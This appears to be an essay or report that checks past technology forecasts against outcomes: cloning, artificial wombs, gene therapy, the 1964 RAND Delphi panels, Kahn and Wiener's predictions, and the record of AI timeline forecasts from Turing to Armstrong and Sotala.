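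Two questions help show whether regulation caused a forecasting error. Did the work go ahead where it was legal, and was a working method waiting for permission? If doctors in one country use a treatment that another country forbids, the law explains the second country's delay. Rules that predate the forecast also cause delay, but the forecaster could have allowed for them.

To tell whether hype caused an error, one can compare the predicted date with the dates that informed people with nothing to gain were giving at the time, and check whether the press dropped any of the forecast's conditions. The comparison has to use documents from before the due date, because otherwise any failed forecast could be labelled hype.

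Technical and regulatory problems delay an event, while hype leads people to forecast too early a date, so both can affect the same forecast. The table lists hype as the main cause only where the forecaster had no plausible route to the result. It leaves out forecasts that are not yet due.

| Made | Event | Date named | Outcome by December 2026 | Main cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
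| 1923, Haldane's fictional student | child from full ectogenesis | 1951 | has not happened | technical | high, though the date is fiction |
| 1971, Watson | birth of a cloned human | 1991–2021 | no verified birth | technical, with law adding to it | medium |
| 1984, McGrath and Solter | mammals cloned by simple nuclear transfer | never | lambs in 1986 | technical: easier than thought | high |
| 1994, Goldsmith | gene therapy available for some illnesses | 1999 | China 2003, Europe 2012, US 2017 | technical, with some hype | medium |
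| 1995, Anderson | reading all of a person's genes | about 2095 | about $1,000 in 2014 | technical: easier than thought | high |
| 1998, Seed | cloned human pregnancy | mid-1999 | none verified | hype | high |
| about 2000, Collins | gene therapy successful for a few conditions | 2010 | in trials by 2010; US products in 2017 | technical, if he meant products | low |
| about 2000, Collins | genome for under $1,000 | 2030 | 2014 | technical: easier than thought | high |
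| 2001, Antinori and Zavos | birth of a cloned human | about the start of 2003 | none verified | hype | high |
| 2001, Clonaid | birth of a cloned human | end of 2001 | unproven claim in 2002 | hype | high |
| 2003, UK Department of Health | gene therapy licences | 2008–2013 | first European licence in 2012 | no error | medium |
| 2017, Flake | first human trial of partial ectogenesis | 2020 | none reported | technical | medium |
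| 2019, Gottlieb and Marks | 10 to 20 cell and gene therapy approvals a year | 2025 | 5 in 2025 | technical | low |
| 2025, Zhang Qifeng story | robot that carries a pregnancy | 2026 | no working robot shown | hype | high |

The British forecast is the only one in the table that came true on time. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, reports that the government's white paper on genetics suggested gene therapy licences within five to ten years, and that critics called it overly optimistic. The European licence for Glybera, which covered Britain, came nine years after the white paper. Only one patient ever received Glybera commercially, so the critics had a point about the value of a licence, but a forecast that sounds like hype can still be right.

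Gottlieb and Marks's forecast is hard to diagnose because the agency that made it also decides the outcome. Some products failed in trials or ran into manufacturing trouble, which are technical causes. But companies' applications are largely confidential, so outsiders cannot see how many adequate products the agency delayed. The three tests also don't cover a company that drops a workable product because too few people will pay for it.

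### Finding someone with nothing to gain

Sociologists who study expectations in science doubt that any forecast is a neutral reading of the evidence. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes expectations partly as "wishful enactments of a desired future". On this view, promises help attract money, staff and permission, and can change what happens. Brown adds that promoters almost have to exaggerate because they compete with others for the same investors. Brown also cites Harro van Lente's finding that advocates have to defend a technology more loudly as doubts grow, until the effort becomes too great and support collapses.

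*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) examined this question in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, using older documents, interviews with researchers, surgeons and regulators, and discussion groups with the public. In the early 1990s, a leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Researchers thought the rest would be straightforward after they overcame hyperacute rejection, the immune system's immediate attack on a foreign organ, but other immune barriers then appeared. This was a technical error, but hype also played a part. A kidney surgeon recalled a prominent scientist who talked as if trials were coming "next week", and thought a drug company had believed it.

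Brown and Michael use the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough" to explain who is likely to be overconfident. People who do the experiments are uncertain because they see what goes wrong. Opponents and competitors are also uncertain, for different reasons. The most confident people are in between, such as investors and other users who know the results but did not produce them. A scientist can be in two of these groups, cautious as a researcher and confident when asking for investment.

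The interviews include a small test of this idea. Around 2002, a biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute predicted that stem cells would hit the "same brick walls as xenotransplantation". The kidney surgeon, who was further from stem cell research, expected stem cells to face fewer obstacles than xenotransplantation because transplanting a pig's kidney was "unnatural". More than twenty years later, few stem cell therapies have reached routine use, according to *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole*. The researcher closer to the work was right, though this is only one pair of interviews.

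A late date doesn't prove honesty either. In *Sociology of low expectations*, Gardner, Samuel and Williams followed a team that gave deep brain stimulation to children and young people with movement disorders, and found that modest, uncertain forecasts could also help a project gain momentum. Kemp's estimate of at least 10 to 15 years for artificial placentas may be his best judgement, but it also protects his team from disappointing anyone soon. Almost every informed person has some interest in the forecast, so in practice the test is to compare it with the views of people whose interests differ, such as rivals, regulators and research funders. If they all give later dates than the forecaster, hype is a good explanation.

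Comparing countries can also help. *Expectations and beliefs in science communication* compares British, Danish and German writing about gene therapy in the early 1990s, and finds that over-optimism was stronger in some countries than in others. All three countries had access to the same scientific results, so something other than the science made some writers more optimistic.

Memory is a poor source for telling these causes apart. One prominent researcher recalled never understanding why people were so optimistic about xenotransplantation, but Brown and Michael, who interviewed the researcher, write that all their interviewees had once been committed to such hopes.

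### Where the conditions get lost

The other half of the hype test is whether the press dropped conditions, and research on exaggeration suggests that press releases often drop them before a journalist is involved. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the original papers and with 668 news stories. About 40% of the releases gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, 33% overstated a causal claim, and 36% of those about animal research overstated what the results meant for people. News stories made this last kind of exaggeration 86% of the time when the release had made it, and 10% of the time when it had not.

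Journalists may still be at fault for copying exaggerated claims, but anyone checking an old forecast should look for the press release before blaming the newspaper. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated an earlier study with releases from 2014 and 2015. The link between exaggeration in releases and in news held for causal claims and for claims that went from animals to people, but not for advice. Exaggerated releases did not get more coverage in either study.

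Caveats also tend to carry over from press releases to news stories. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* adds 534 releases from scientific journals to the first group, for a total of 996 releases and 1,250 news stories. When a release included a caveat, the odds that the news story included one were more than nine times higher, and journalists were no less likely to cover it. These studies are observational, so they cannot prove that the release caused the wording of the story, since a scientist may have said the same thing to the press office and the journalist. They also did not measure dates. The result about animals is the most relevant here, because a forecast about human babies based on lambs also extrapolates from animals to humans.

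*Ocular gene transfer in the spotlight* (Benjaminy and Bubela, 2014) analysed 158 American, British and Canadian newspaper articles from 1990 to mid-2012 about gene therapy for inherited and age-related blindness. All the articles mentioned benefits, but only 43% mentioned a risk and only 13%, about twenty articles, gave any timeline. The articles encouraged readers to expect treatment soon, mostly without giving a date that could prove wrong, so a collection of dated forecasts misses most of this kind of hype.

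Benjaminy and Bubela compared four dated statements with what happened. Two appeared on 28 April 2008. The *Daily Telegraph* wrote that gene therapy for age-related macular degeneration could be ready for testing on people within five years. Trials began in 2010, a delay ratio of about 0.4. The *Guardian* reported that a treatment for Leber congenital amaurosis, a rare inherited blindness, might be approved in two to three years. Luxturna, the first to be approved, took more than nine years, a ratio of at least 3.2.

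Forecasts of when a trial will start can be wrong, just as forecasts of approval can. In April 2001 Jean Bennett, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, hoped to begin trials for Leber congenital amaurosis in about two years, but they began in 2007. The remaining statement, from 2012, was that treatment for achromatopsia, a form of colour blindness, could be four or five years away, and the FDA has still not approved one. Benjaminy and Bubela chose these four statements as illustrations, so the three late ones are weak evidence of how often such dates are missed. They also entered Bennett's hope in their table as a prediction for 2003, which shows that people who collect forecasts can drop conditions as easily as reporters can.

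### Human cloning: unsafe and banned

Watson's forecast clearly involves a technical error. Nobody had cloned a mammal from an adult's cell when his forecast window opened in 1991, and no primate cloned this way had survived infancy by the time it closed in 2021.

The regulatory test is much less informative. No working method has gone unused for lack of permission, but a successful ban would produce the same result. If doctors may not put a cloned embryo into a woman, they cannot find out how to make it safe, so the method never reaches the point where only permission is missing. The test is therefore biased against finding that law caused a delay, most strongly where a ban comes early.

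One way to separate scientific from legal causes is to look at related work that was legal. Monkey cloning was legal, but it took until 2018 and worked only with fetal cells. Making cloned human embryos for stem cells was legal in Britain and much of the United States, yet nobody obtained stem cells from one until 2013. Both were slow for scientific reasons, and both would have been necessary steps towards a cloned baby. The United States also never passed a federal ban on human cloning, although the FDA claimed authority over it, and the people who announced cloning attempts around 2001 could not produce a child.

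He Jiankui's edited babies were born against the advice of an international summit, which suggests that ethical objections alone do not stop a technique that one determined researcher can carry out. Some people have been determined to clone humans too, but a cloner would probably need dozens of egg donors and surrogates, who are much harder to recruit in secret. He Jiankui needed only ordinary IVF and an injection. A law against cloning is therefore easier to enforce than one against embryo editing.

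Law and safety also influence each other. President Clinton's advisory commission recommended a moratorium mainly because cloning was dangerous, so technical failure helped cause the legal restriction. Opposition to IVF weakened once healthy children were born. If cloned monkeys had been healthy in 1997, governments might have written different laws.

Science probably caused most of the delay in human cloning until about 2018, and law has probably mattered more since then because the next step is to improve the method in people. Progress in monkeys could later test this. If researchers can one day clone monkeys from adult cells about as safely as they produce them by IVF, and no human has yet been cloned, law and ethical refusal will be the main cause.

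### Artificial wombs: waiting for a regulator

Flake's missed date for the artificial womb looks more like a scientific error than a regulatory one, even though the device cannot enter a human trial in the United States without the FDA's agreement. His forecast needed evidence that the device is safe for an animal as small as a 23-week baby and with a brain as immature. That evidence was missing, and the FDA's advisers were still discussing the gap in 2023.

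Teams outside the United States answer to other regulators, and none has reported a human trial either. If caution among American regulators were the main obstacle, teams in Perth or Barcelona should be ahead. Kemp, whose group works in Australia, expects a long wait for technical reasons, according to Xinhua.

It helps to ask whether a careful surgeon would want the evidence a regulator demands even if the regulator didn't demand it. A surgeon who wanted to avoid bleeding in a baby's brain would want better evidence than lambs can give, so the delay in getting that evidence is technical, even if an agency also requires it. But if the FDA insisted on success in baboons and human trials stalled as a result, some of the delay would be regulatory. Baboon fetuses are smaller and weaker than human babies, so the device might fail in them for reasons that do not apply to babies.

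The rating in the table is only "medium" because developers discuss their plans with regulators in private. A refused application might never become public.

### The hype cycle

The hype cycle, a popular chart that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995, offers a simpler explanation of why technologies arrive late. It shows attention to a new technology climbing to a "peak of inflated expectations", falling into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rising gradually to a plateau of productive use. Gartner (2003) told clients to expect that most technologies "will inevitably progress" through this pattern. If that were true, disappointment would be a sign that success was coming.

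According to *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), a 2020 study by Kaivo-oja of 151 emerging technologies found that most passed through all five stages of the hype cycle before wide acceptance. But Dedehayir and Steinert, in *The hype cycle model* (2016), looked for the cycle in Gartner's own databases and found that the data did not fit the reports well. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, went through every chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 for Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) and concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" (quoted in *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*). He thinks people believe in the cycle because they remember the technologies that recovered.

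The chart's vertical axis is also unclear. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, point out that it has stood for both expectations and visibility, and that researchers have measured it with patents, press coverage or internet searches. These measures need not peak at the same time. The technology writer David Gerard objects that the curve isn't based on empirical studies and doesn't account for technologies that don't follow it. He adds that advocates of failed technologies like the curve because it implies that success is inevitable.

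The history of gene therapy looks like a hype cycle. Enthusiasm peaked in the 1990s, a death and several cancers followed, and approvals came later. Enthusiasm for human cloning peaked around 2001 and then collapsed, but it never reached a plateau because other methods took over cloning's medical purpose. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared gene therapy with internet telephony and high-temperature superconductors in *Comparing technological hype cycles* and concluded that the patterns vary a lot. Even where the curve fits, it cannot show the cause of a delay, because attention falls in the same way after a failed experiment, a ban or an exposed fraud.

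### Late and early errors

Forecasts of artificial wombs missed mainly because of technical error. The one exception is a false announcement about a pregnancy robot, which was driven by hype. No one has yet shown that the law held back a working device. Technical error was also the main cause for gene therapy, though overselling in the 1990s made some forecast dates earlier than the evidence justified. For human cloning, the causes are mixed. Science explains most of Watson's missed forecast, hype explains the promises made from 1998 to 2001, and law probably explains a growing part of why there is still no cloned human.

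If Collins meant products by "successful", ten of the fourteen events in the table were late or have not happened. Six of those ten are mainly technical errors and four are mainly hype. None is mainly regulatory, but the test easily misses an early ban.

All three events that came earlier than forecast reflect technical errors in the forecasts. Publicity is unlikely to explain a forecast that was too late, because promoters usually gain from promising something sooner, although "biologically impossible" was a striking claim too. Law could bring an event forward, for example through public funding or faster licensing, but it did not in any of these cases.

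Technical forecasts were also too optimistic or too pessimistic for different reasons. Most of the optimistic ones assumed that a method that worked in a dish, a frog or a lamb would work in a person, but problems in the human body caused delays. Advances came sooner than forecast when they relied on methods the forecasters had not allowed for. McGrath and Solter had tested fertilised eggs, but Willadsen succeeded with unfertilised ones. Anderson and Collins underestimated how much new machines would lower the cost of reading DNA. Those advances happened in laboratories, where researchers could fail many times without harming a patient.

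## Did the same experts forecast biology and computing equally well?

The missed dates for artificial wombs, cloning and gene therapy might mean that biology is unusually hard to forecast, or that people forecast most technologies badly. One way to tell is to compare the dates that one group predicted for advances in biology and computing, at the same time and by the same method. RAND ran such a study in 1963 and 1964.

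### How the RAND panels reached a date

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and revise. RAND researchers had developed it as an alternative to round-table discussion, where a persuasive or senior speaker can sway the others and people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart.

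The science panel's four rounds worked as follows:

1. The panel listed inventions and discoveries that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the answers to 49 items.
2. For each item, every respondent spread 100 percentage points over a series of periods, ending with "later than 2013" and "never". Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each person gave the item a 50% chance. They then took the median of those years and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarter of the answers.
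3. They announced that the panel broadly agreed on ten items. From the other 39 they picked 17, reworded the unclear ones, and asked anyone whose date fell well outside the group's range to give a reason.
4. They sent out the majority's view with the minority's reasons, and asked once more for the years by which each item had a 50% and a 90% chance.

The median forecast for correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes was initially 1993, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033. By the last round, the median was 2000 and the middle half had narrowed to 1990 to 2010. A minority expected it to take longer or never happen, arguing that doctors would have to change the genes during embryonic development, when the fetus is out of reach, which would first require developing "gestation in vitro".

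This objection is the closest any of the panels came to forecasting an artificial womb, and none of them dated one. *Missed Predictions* (2023), a list in the church magazine Philadelphia Trumpet, gives 2015 for "fetuses grown in artificial wombs" and credits Jerrold Maxmen's 1976 book *The Post-Physician Era*. Some other dates on the list, such as 2007 for biochemicals that help new organs and limbs to grow, match the RAND medians, so readers could easily mistake them all for RAND's. Gordon later co-wrote a catalogue of medical forecasts for the US Coast Guard, *Study to Determine the Evolution of Advances in Medical Technology* (Gordon, Mason and Truitt, 1980), which classes another of Maxmen's dates as the intuitive judgement of a single expert, not a Delphi result. The 2015 date is therefore probably one man's opinion, and it is second-hand, so it should not be scored.

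### The dates side by side

The science panel forecast dates for advances in both biology and computing, and the automation panel forecast dates for the more ambitious computing items. Gordon and Helmer listed items in order of median forecast date. Where the table gives a range of years, the range is based on the item's place in that order.

| Item | Panel | Median year | Outcome by December 2026 | Delay ratio |
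|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted artificial organs of plastic and electronics | science | 1975–1983 | first permanent artificial heart in 1982 | about 1 to 1.6 |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | science | 1994 | has not happened | at least 2.1 |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | science | 2000 | boys in Paris treated successfully from 1999 | about 1 |
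| Biochemicals that make new organs and limbs grow | science | 2007 | has not happened | at least 1.4 |
| Chemical control of ageing, adding 50 years of life | science | about 2020 | has not happened | at least 1.1 |
| Automated language translators | science | 1971–1975 | crude by 1970, fluent from about 2016 | below 1, or about 5 to 7 |
| Central data store with wide access | science | 1975–1983 | commercial online databases from 1972 | below 1 |
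| Translators with correct grammar | automation | 1974–1979 | about 2016 | about 3.5 to 5 |
| Widespread robot services, including household robots | automation | 1979–1990 | only narrow machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners | at least 2.4 |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | automation | 1990 | mid-2020s | about 2.3 |

The biology forecasts look no worse than the computing forecasts here. The science panel was almost exactly right about gene therapy 36 years in advance, but it expected good machine translation about four decades too soon. In 1966, two years after the study, an American government committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the research funding disappeared.

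The panel may have been lucky with gene therapy. In 1964 nobody could cut and join DNA or use a disabled virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells, so the respondents could not have worked out the date from the steps required. The minority had in mind only changes made before birth, but the treatment that arrived on time was somatic, and doctors gave it to children after birth.

The 90% dates show overconfidence in both fields. For events that the science, automation and space panels expected by 2000, the 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. At that ratio, the automation panel would have given the IQ machine a 90% chance by about 2011, and the science panel would have given general immunisation a 90% chance by 2018. Neither happened by those dates. Time's *The Futurists*, an essay on forecasts for the year 2000 that quotes Helmer, reported that nearly all experts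 expected bacterial and viral diseases to be virtually wiped out by 2000, but a quarter of the RAND panel had put even the 50% date for immunisation in 2000 or later.

### What the medians rest on

These medians come from very few people. The science panel returned 11 to 23 questionnaires per round, and the automation panel returned 10 to 19. Nearly half of the science panel's participants answered only one round, so the dates converged partly because the respondents changed between rounds.

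Hardly any of the respondents seem to have been specialists in biology. Gordon and Helmer's list of professions has engineers, physical scientists, mathematicians, economists, social scientists, writers, operations analysts and one military officer, but no biologists or physicians. RAND (1963) invited Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who thought the problem of cloning was about to be solved, to join the science panel partway through. Gordon and Helmer do not name him among the 31 outside participants, but they named only people who had given permission. The computing forecasts had better-placed respondents, such as the computing pioneer Richard Hamming of Bell Laboratories, although the list does not say which panel he was on.

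Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous. The IQ item began as "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of those who answered said "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced it with a machine scoring above 150 on an IQ test, and the median became 1995, then 1990. They presented this as a success in reaching agreement. But a machine could reach that score without being the most significant intelligence on Earth, so the panel had agreed on a different and easier event.

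People can also dispute whether a vaguely defined event happened. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a RAND retrospective, counts automated translators, artificial organs and oral contraception as predictions that came true. That is fair if the question is whether these things exist, but a planner who relied on the forecast date for good translation would have been wrong by about 40 years. The contraceptive pill was already on sale in 1964, so the panel forecast only that birth control would become cheaper and simpler.

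### Sackman's attack on the method

Ten years later, RAND published an attack on the method it had invented. Harold Sackman had examined about 150 Delphi studies. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and unvalidated, and urged governments and companies to drop it until somebody had established its principles by experiment. Sackman objected that:

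- laypeople and "experts" often gave indistinguishable answers
- organisers chose experts by no method that anyone else could repeat
- panels made snap judgements on complex questions
- the agreement that emerged was the product of group suggestion
- nobody checked the forecasts against independent evidence

Gordon and Helmer's figures support the point about group suggestion. Between the first and last time they asked a question, the gap between the quartiles of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original size. The respondents had learned little new in those months except what the others thought. Gordon and Helmer conceded that seeing the others' views put mild, anonymous social pressure on people, but they considered this better than pressure from a prominent person in a face-to-face meeting.

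Defenders of the method replied in 1975. Joseph Coates's *In Defense of Delphi* argued that Delphi is a last resort for complex problems that nobody can model adequately, so it should not be held to the standards of a psychology experiment. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor, but said that Sackman had confused bad applications with a bad method. Both replies have some merit, and Sackman himself described the unreliability of most Delphi results as "suggested, but not proven". Rowe and Wright (1999) later reviewed experiments on the method and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual opinions in 12 studies and less accurate in two. But most of those experiments used general-knowledge questions or short-range forecasts, so they provide little evidence of how well Delphi predicts a date 36 years away.

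The strongest objection in 1974 was Sackman's demand for independent evidence, and later events have now supplied some of it. The results for the 1964 forecasts are mixed. The panels' range of dates narrowed most for the IQ machine, which came decades late, but it also narrowed for gene therapy, where the date was right. Agreement among the respondents was therefore poor evidence that a date was correct, in biology or in computing.

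### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

A larger test suggests the opposite. In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For a study published in 2002, Richard Albright asked eight people with experience in a range of scientific fields to rate each prediction independently from 1 ("bingo") to 5 ("what were they thinking?"). A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 passed.

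Albright reported that the judges rated about 80% of the predictions in computers and communications as correct, but fewer than half in every other field. The four best-rated predictions were cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. Two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation, and the other two were about cheap missile defence and mining with nuclear explosives.

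Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, a review for Open Philanthropy, found the overall figure hard to interpret. Nobody in 1967 had polled other experts on the same 100 items, so we can't tell which predictions were bold and which were obvious. Many were so vague that the judges disagreed about whether they had happened, including "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". Averaging the judges' ratings is also technically improper for the type of scale they used, although Muehlhauser doubted that it changed the overall result.

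Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each of their 100 main predictions, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser considered a milder reading, but rejected it because a separate list of 25 "less likely" possibilities had odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%. Kahn and Wiener must therefore have thought the main predictions likelier than that. If they gave each one a 90% chance and 45% came true, their average Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

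Kahn and Wiener's "less likely" list included both "true" artificial intelligence and the artificial growth of new limbs and organs. Neither had arrived by 2000. They gave both the same wide range of odds, from 17% to 83%, so they did not assume that progress in computers would lead to machine intelligence.

Albright's result and the RAND dates are consistent if computing forecasts are divided into two kinds. Kahn and Wiener did well on computers and communications equipment, which engineers were already building and steadily improving. The RAND panels had similar success with the central data store. Both groups did badly when a machine had to do something people do without knowing how, such as understanding a sentence or tidying a room. Growing a new limb is a similar problem, because the body grows limbs before birth in a way that nobody in the 1960s could describe or copy.

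### When graders disagree

Scores like Albright's depend heavily on who does the scoring. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for forecasts about computers, has claimed an accuracy of 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct". Dan Luu, an engineer, checked the Wikipedia list of predictions cited in an article that repeated the claim, and put the figure at 7%. The gap is too large to come from a few borderline cases, so the graders must have had very different ideas of what counts as a prediction coming true.

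Luu scored other people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and they all did badly. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%, and several others were too vague to score. Luu then added people remembered as good forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims. Luu concluded that accurate forecasters know their subject deeply and learn from their mistakes, while poor ones apply one big idea to everything. This is plausible, but the successful forecasters are weak evidence for it because Luu chose them from memory. Caplan's perfect score also shows that a forecaster can be accurate by making only safe predictions.

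Kurzweil made the same mistake in biology and computing: he extended a curve without asking what was driving it. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year annually. Luu found that life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil also expected computer performance to improve at an accelerating exponential rate, although chip engineers already knew that an important source of their gains was about to run out.

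Japan's national surveys are much larger than RAND's. About every five years since 1971, Japanese government agencies have asked thousands of specialists when hundreds of developments will happen, usually over the next 30 years. The government's science policy institute reviewed the 1971 survey about 20 years later and judged that roughly two-thirds of the developments had happened at least partly, but only a minority fully. The Japanese specialists look better than Kahn and Wiener if partial success counts and worse if it doesn't. A fair comparison would need the same judges to apply one scale to both lists.

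### Biomedicine as a reference class for AI

This evidence only partly supports the objection that biology is a special case and should be left out of a reference class for AI. Albright's judges found computing forecasts much more accurate than the rest. But the forecasts most like today's questions about AI are about machines that translate, pass intelligence tests and work around the house, and in the 1964 study those machines fell at least as far behind their forecast dates as the biomedical advances did. The RAND panels forecast a date for gene therapy, but not for cloning or artificial wombs, and gene therapy arrived on time.

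The ratios in the RAND table are too weak a basis for a correction factor for AI. The table covers only ten items, two of them about translation, and a different choice of items or a stricter definition of "translator" would change the ratios. It also comes from a single study, whose two panels may have shared the mood of the early 1960s. The table is better evidence against dismissing the biomedical record on the grounds that computers improve predictably. Computers did improve predictably from 1964 to 2000, but they did not produce the machine intelligence that the automation panel expected.

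It is better to choose cases by the evidence the forecaster had. Someone who extends a measured trend in a product already on sale, whether DNA sequencing or telephone service, has a stronger basis for a forecast than someone who names a date for something that has never worked and cannot list the steps to it. By this test, forecasts of artificial wombs and human cloning belong with the AI forecasts of the 1960s. Whether they also belong with the AI forecasts of 2026 depends on how much of the remaining work in AI forecasters can now measure.

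## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

In 1964 the RAND panel thought a machine would score above 150 on an IQ test by 1990. Some leading AI researchers of the time expected more than that, and sooner, and they were wrong by decades. In the past few years, AI has mostly passed tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge well before forecasters expected. Forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy have a different record.

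### Machines within a generation

Alan Turing made one of the earliest forecasts, and it was more accurate than those that followed. In 1950 he wrote that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person in typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. No program managed this by 2000. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2024, people who chatted with GPT-4 for five minutes took it for a human 54% of the time.

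Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had recently helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, were much bolder. In a 1958 article based on a talk Simon gave in November 1957, they forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics valued. They also forecast that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs by then. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s, but the theorem forecast is harder to date because a person had thought of the conjecture. Psychologists still write most of their theories in words.

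Simon went further in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, predicting that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines. *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. He said the magazine had misquoted him, so that forecast should not be scored.

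| Forecast | Event | Date named | Outcome by December 2026 | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | computer often passes for a person in a five-minute chat | about 2000 | about 2024 | about 1.5 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | computer is world chess champion | 1968 | 1997 | 3.9 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1968 | 1996 at the earliest, 2026 on a strict reading | 3.8 to 6.8 |
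| Simon, 1965 | machines can do any human work | 1985 | has not happened | at least 3 |
| Minsky, 1967 | few areas of intellect beyond machines | 1992–1997 | arguably the mid-2020s | about 2 |

Some founders of the field were also optimistic about much shorter periods. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) has five case studies, including the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. The workshop's organisers proposed that ten carefully chosen people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language.

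Forecasts by a few famous men are a poor guide to what the field believed. In 1973, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie published a survey of about ten times as many people as had made the well-known public predictions from before 1980. Its results suggest that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. As in biology, people remember the bold predictions, so early AI forecasting looks less accurate than it was.

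### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, tried to check the record more systematically. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 dated the arrival of a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong turned each of the 95 into a single year by these rules:

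- If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the predictor gave a year for a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the prediction came from a group, he took the date of its median member.
- If the predictor dated only a weaker or a superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged, because the list had about as many of one as of the other.

These rules make the predictions comparable, but they discard a lot of information. A vague phrase such as "during this century" became a specific year, and Michie's whole survey seems to have become one entry, with the same weight as one journalist's guess.

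The dates were scattered widely, and experts often disagreed by fifty years. The one cluster was made up of 34 of the 95 predictions, which put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala discussed a common explanation, that a date about twenty years away makes the predictor's work seem important but will not embarrass them during their career. They considered the cluster only weak evidence that experts favour such dates.

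They found no support for another popular theory, the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live, only 12 (22%) put AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column about how each person reached the prediction and read the label "expert authority" as "expert". That label covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts, while experts who gave arguments were counted as non-experts. Ray Kurzweil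 and the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

Armstrong then compared people by occupation:

| Group | Dates 10–25 years away | Dates over 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people trying to build general AI gave the earliest dates, and other AI researchers were considerably more cautious. This could mean that the builders know more, or that people who expect general AI soon choose to work on it. The data are sparse, and Grace did not have time to repeat the full analysis with a proper classification. Anyone who cites the 2012 paper for the claim that AI experts know no more than the public is citing a result its authors have abandoned. The test of the Maes-Garreau law did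 not use the faulty column, so its result still stands.

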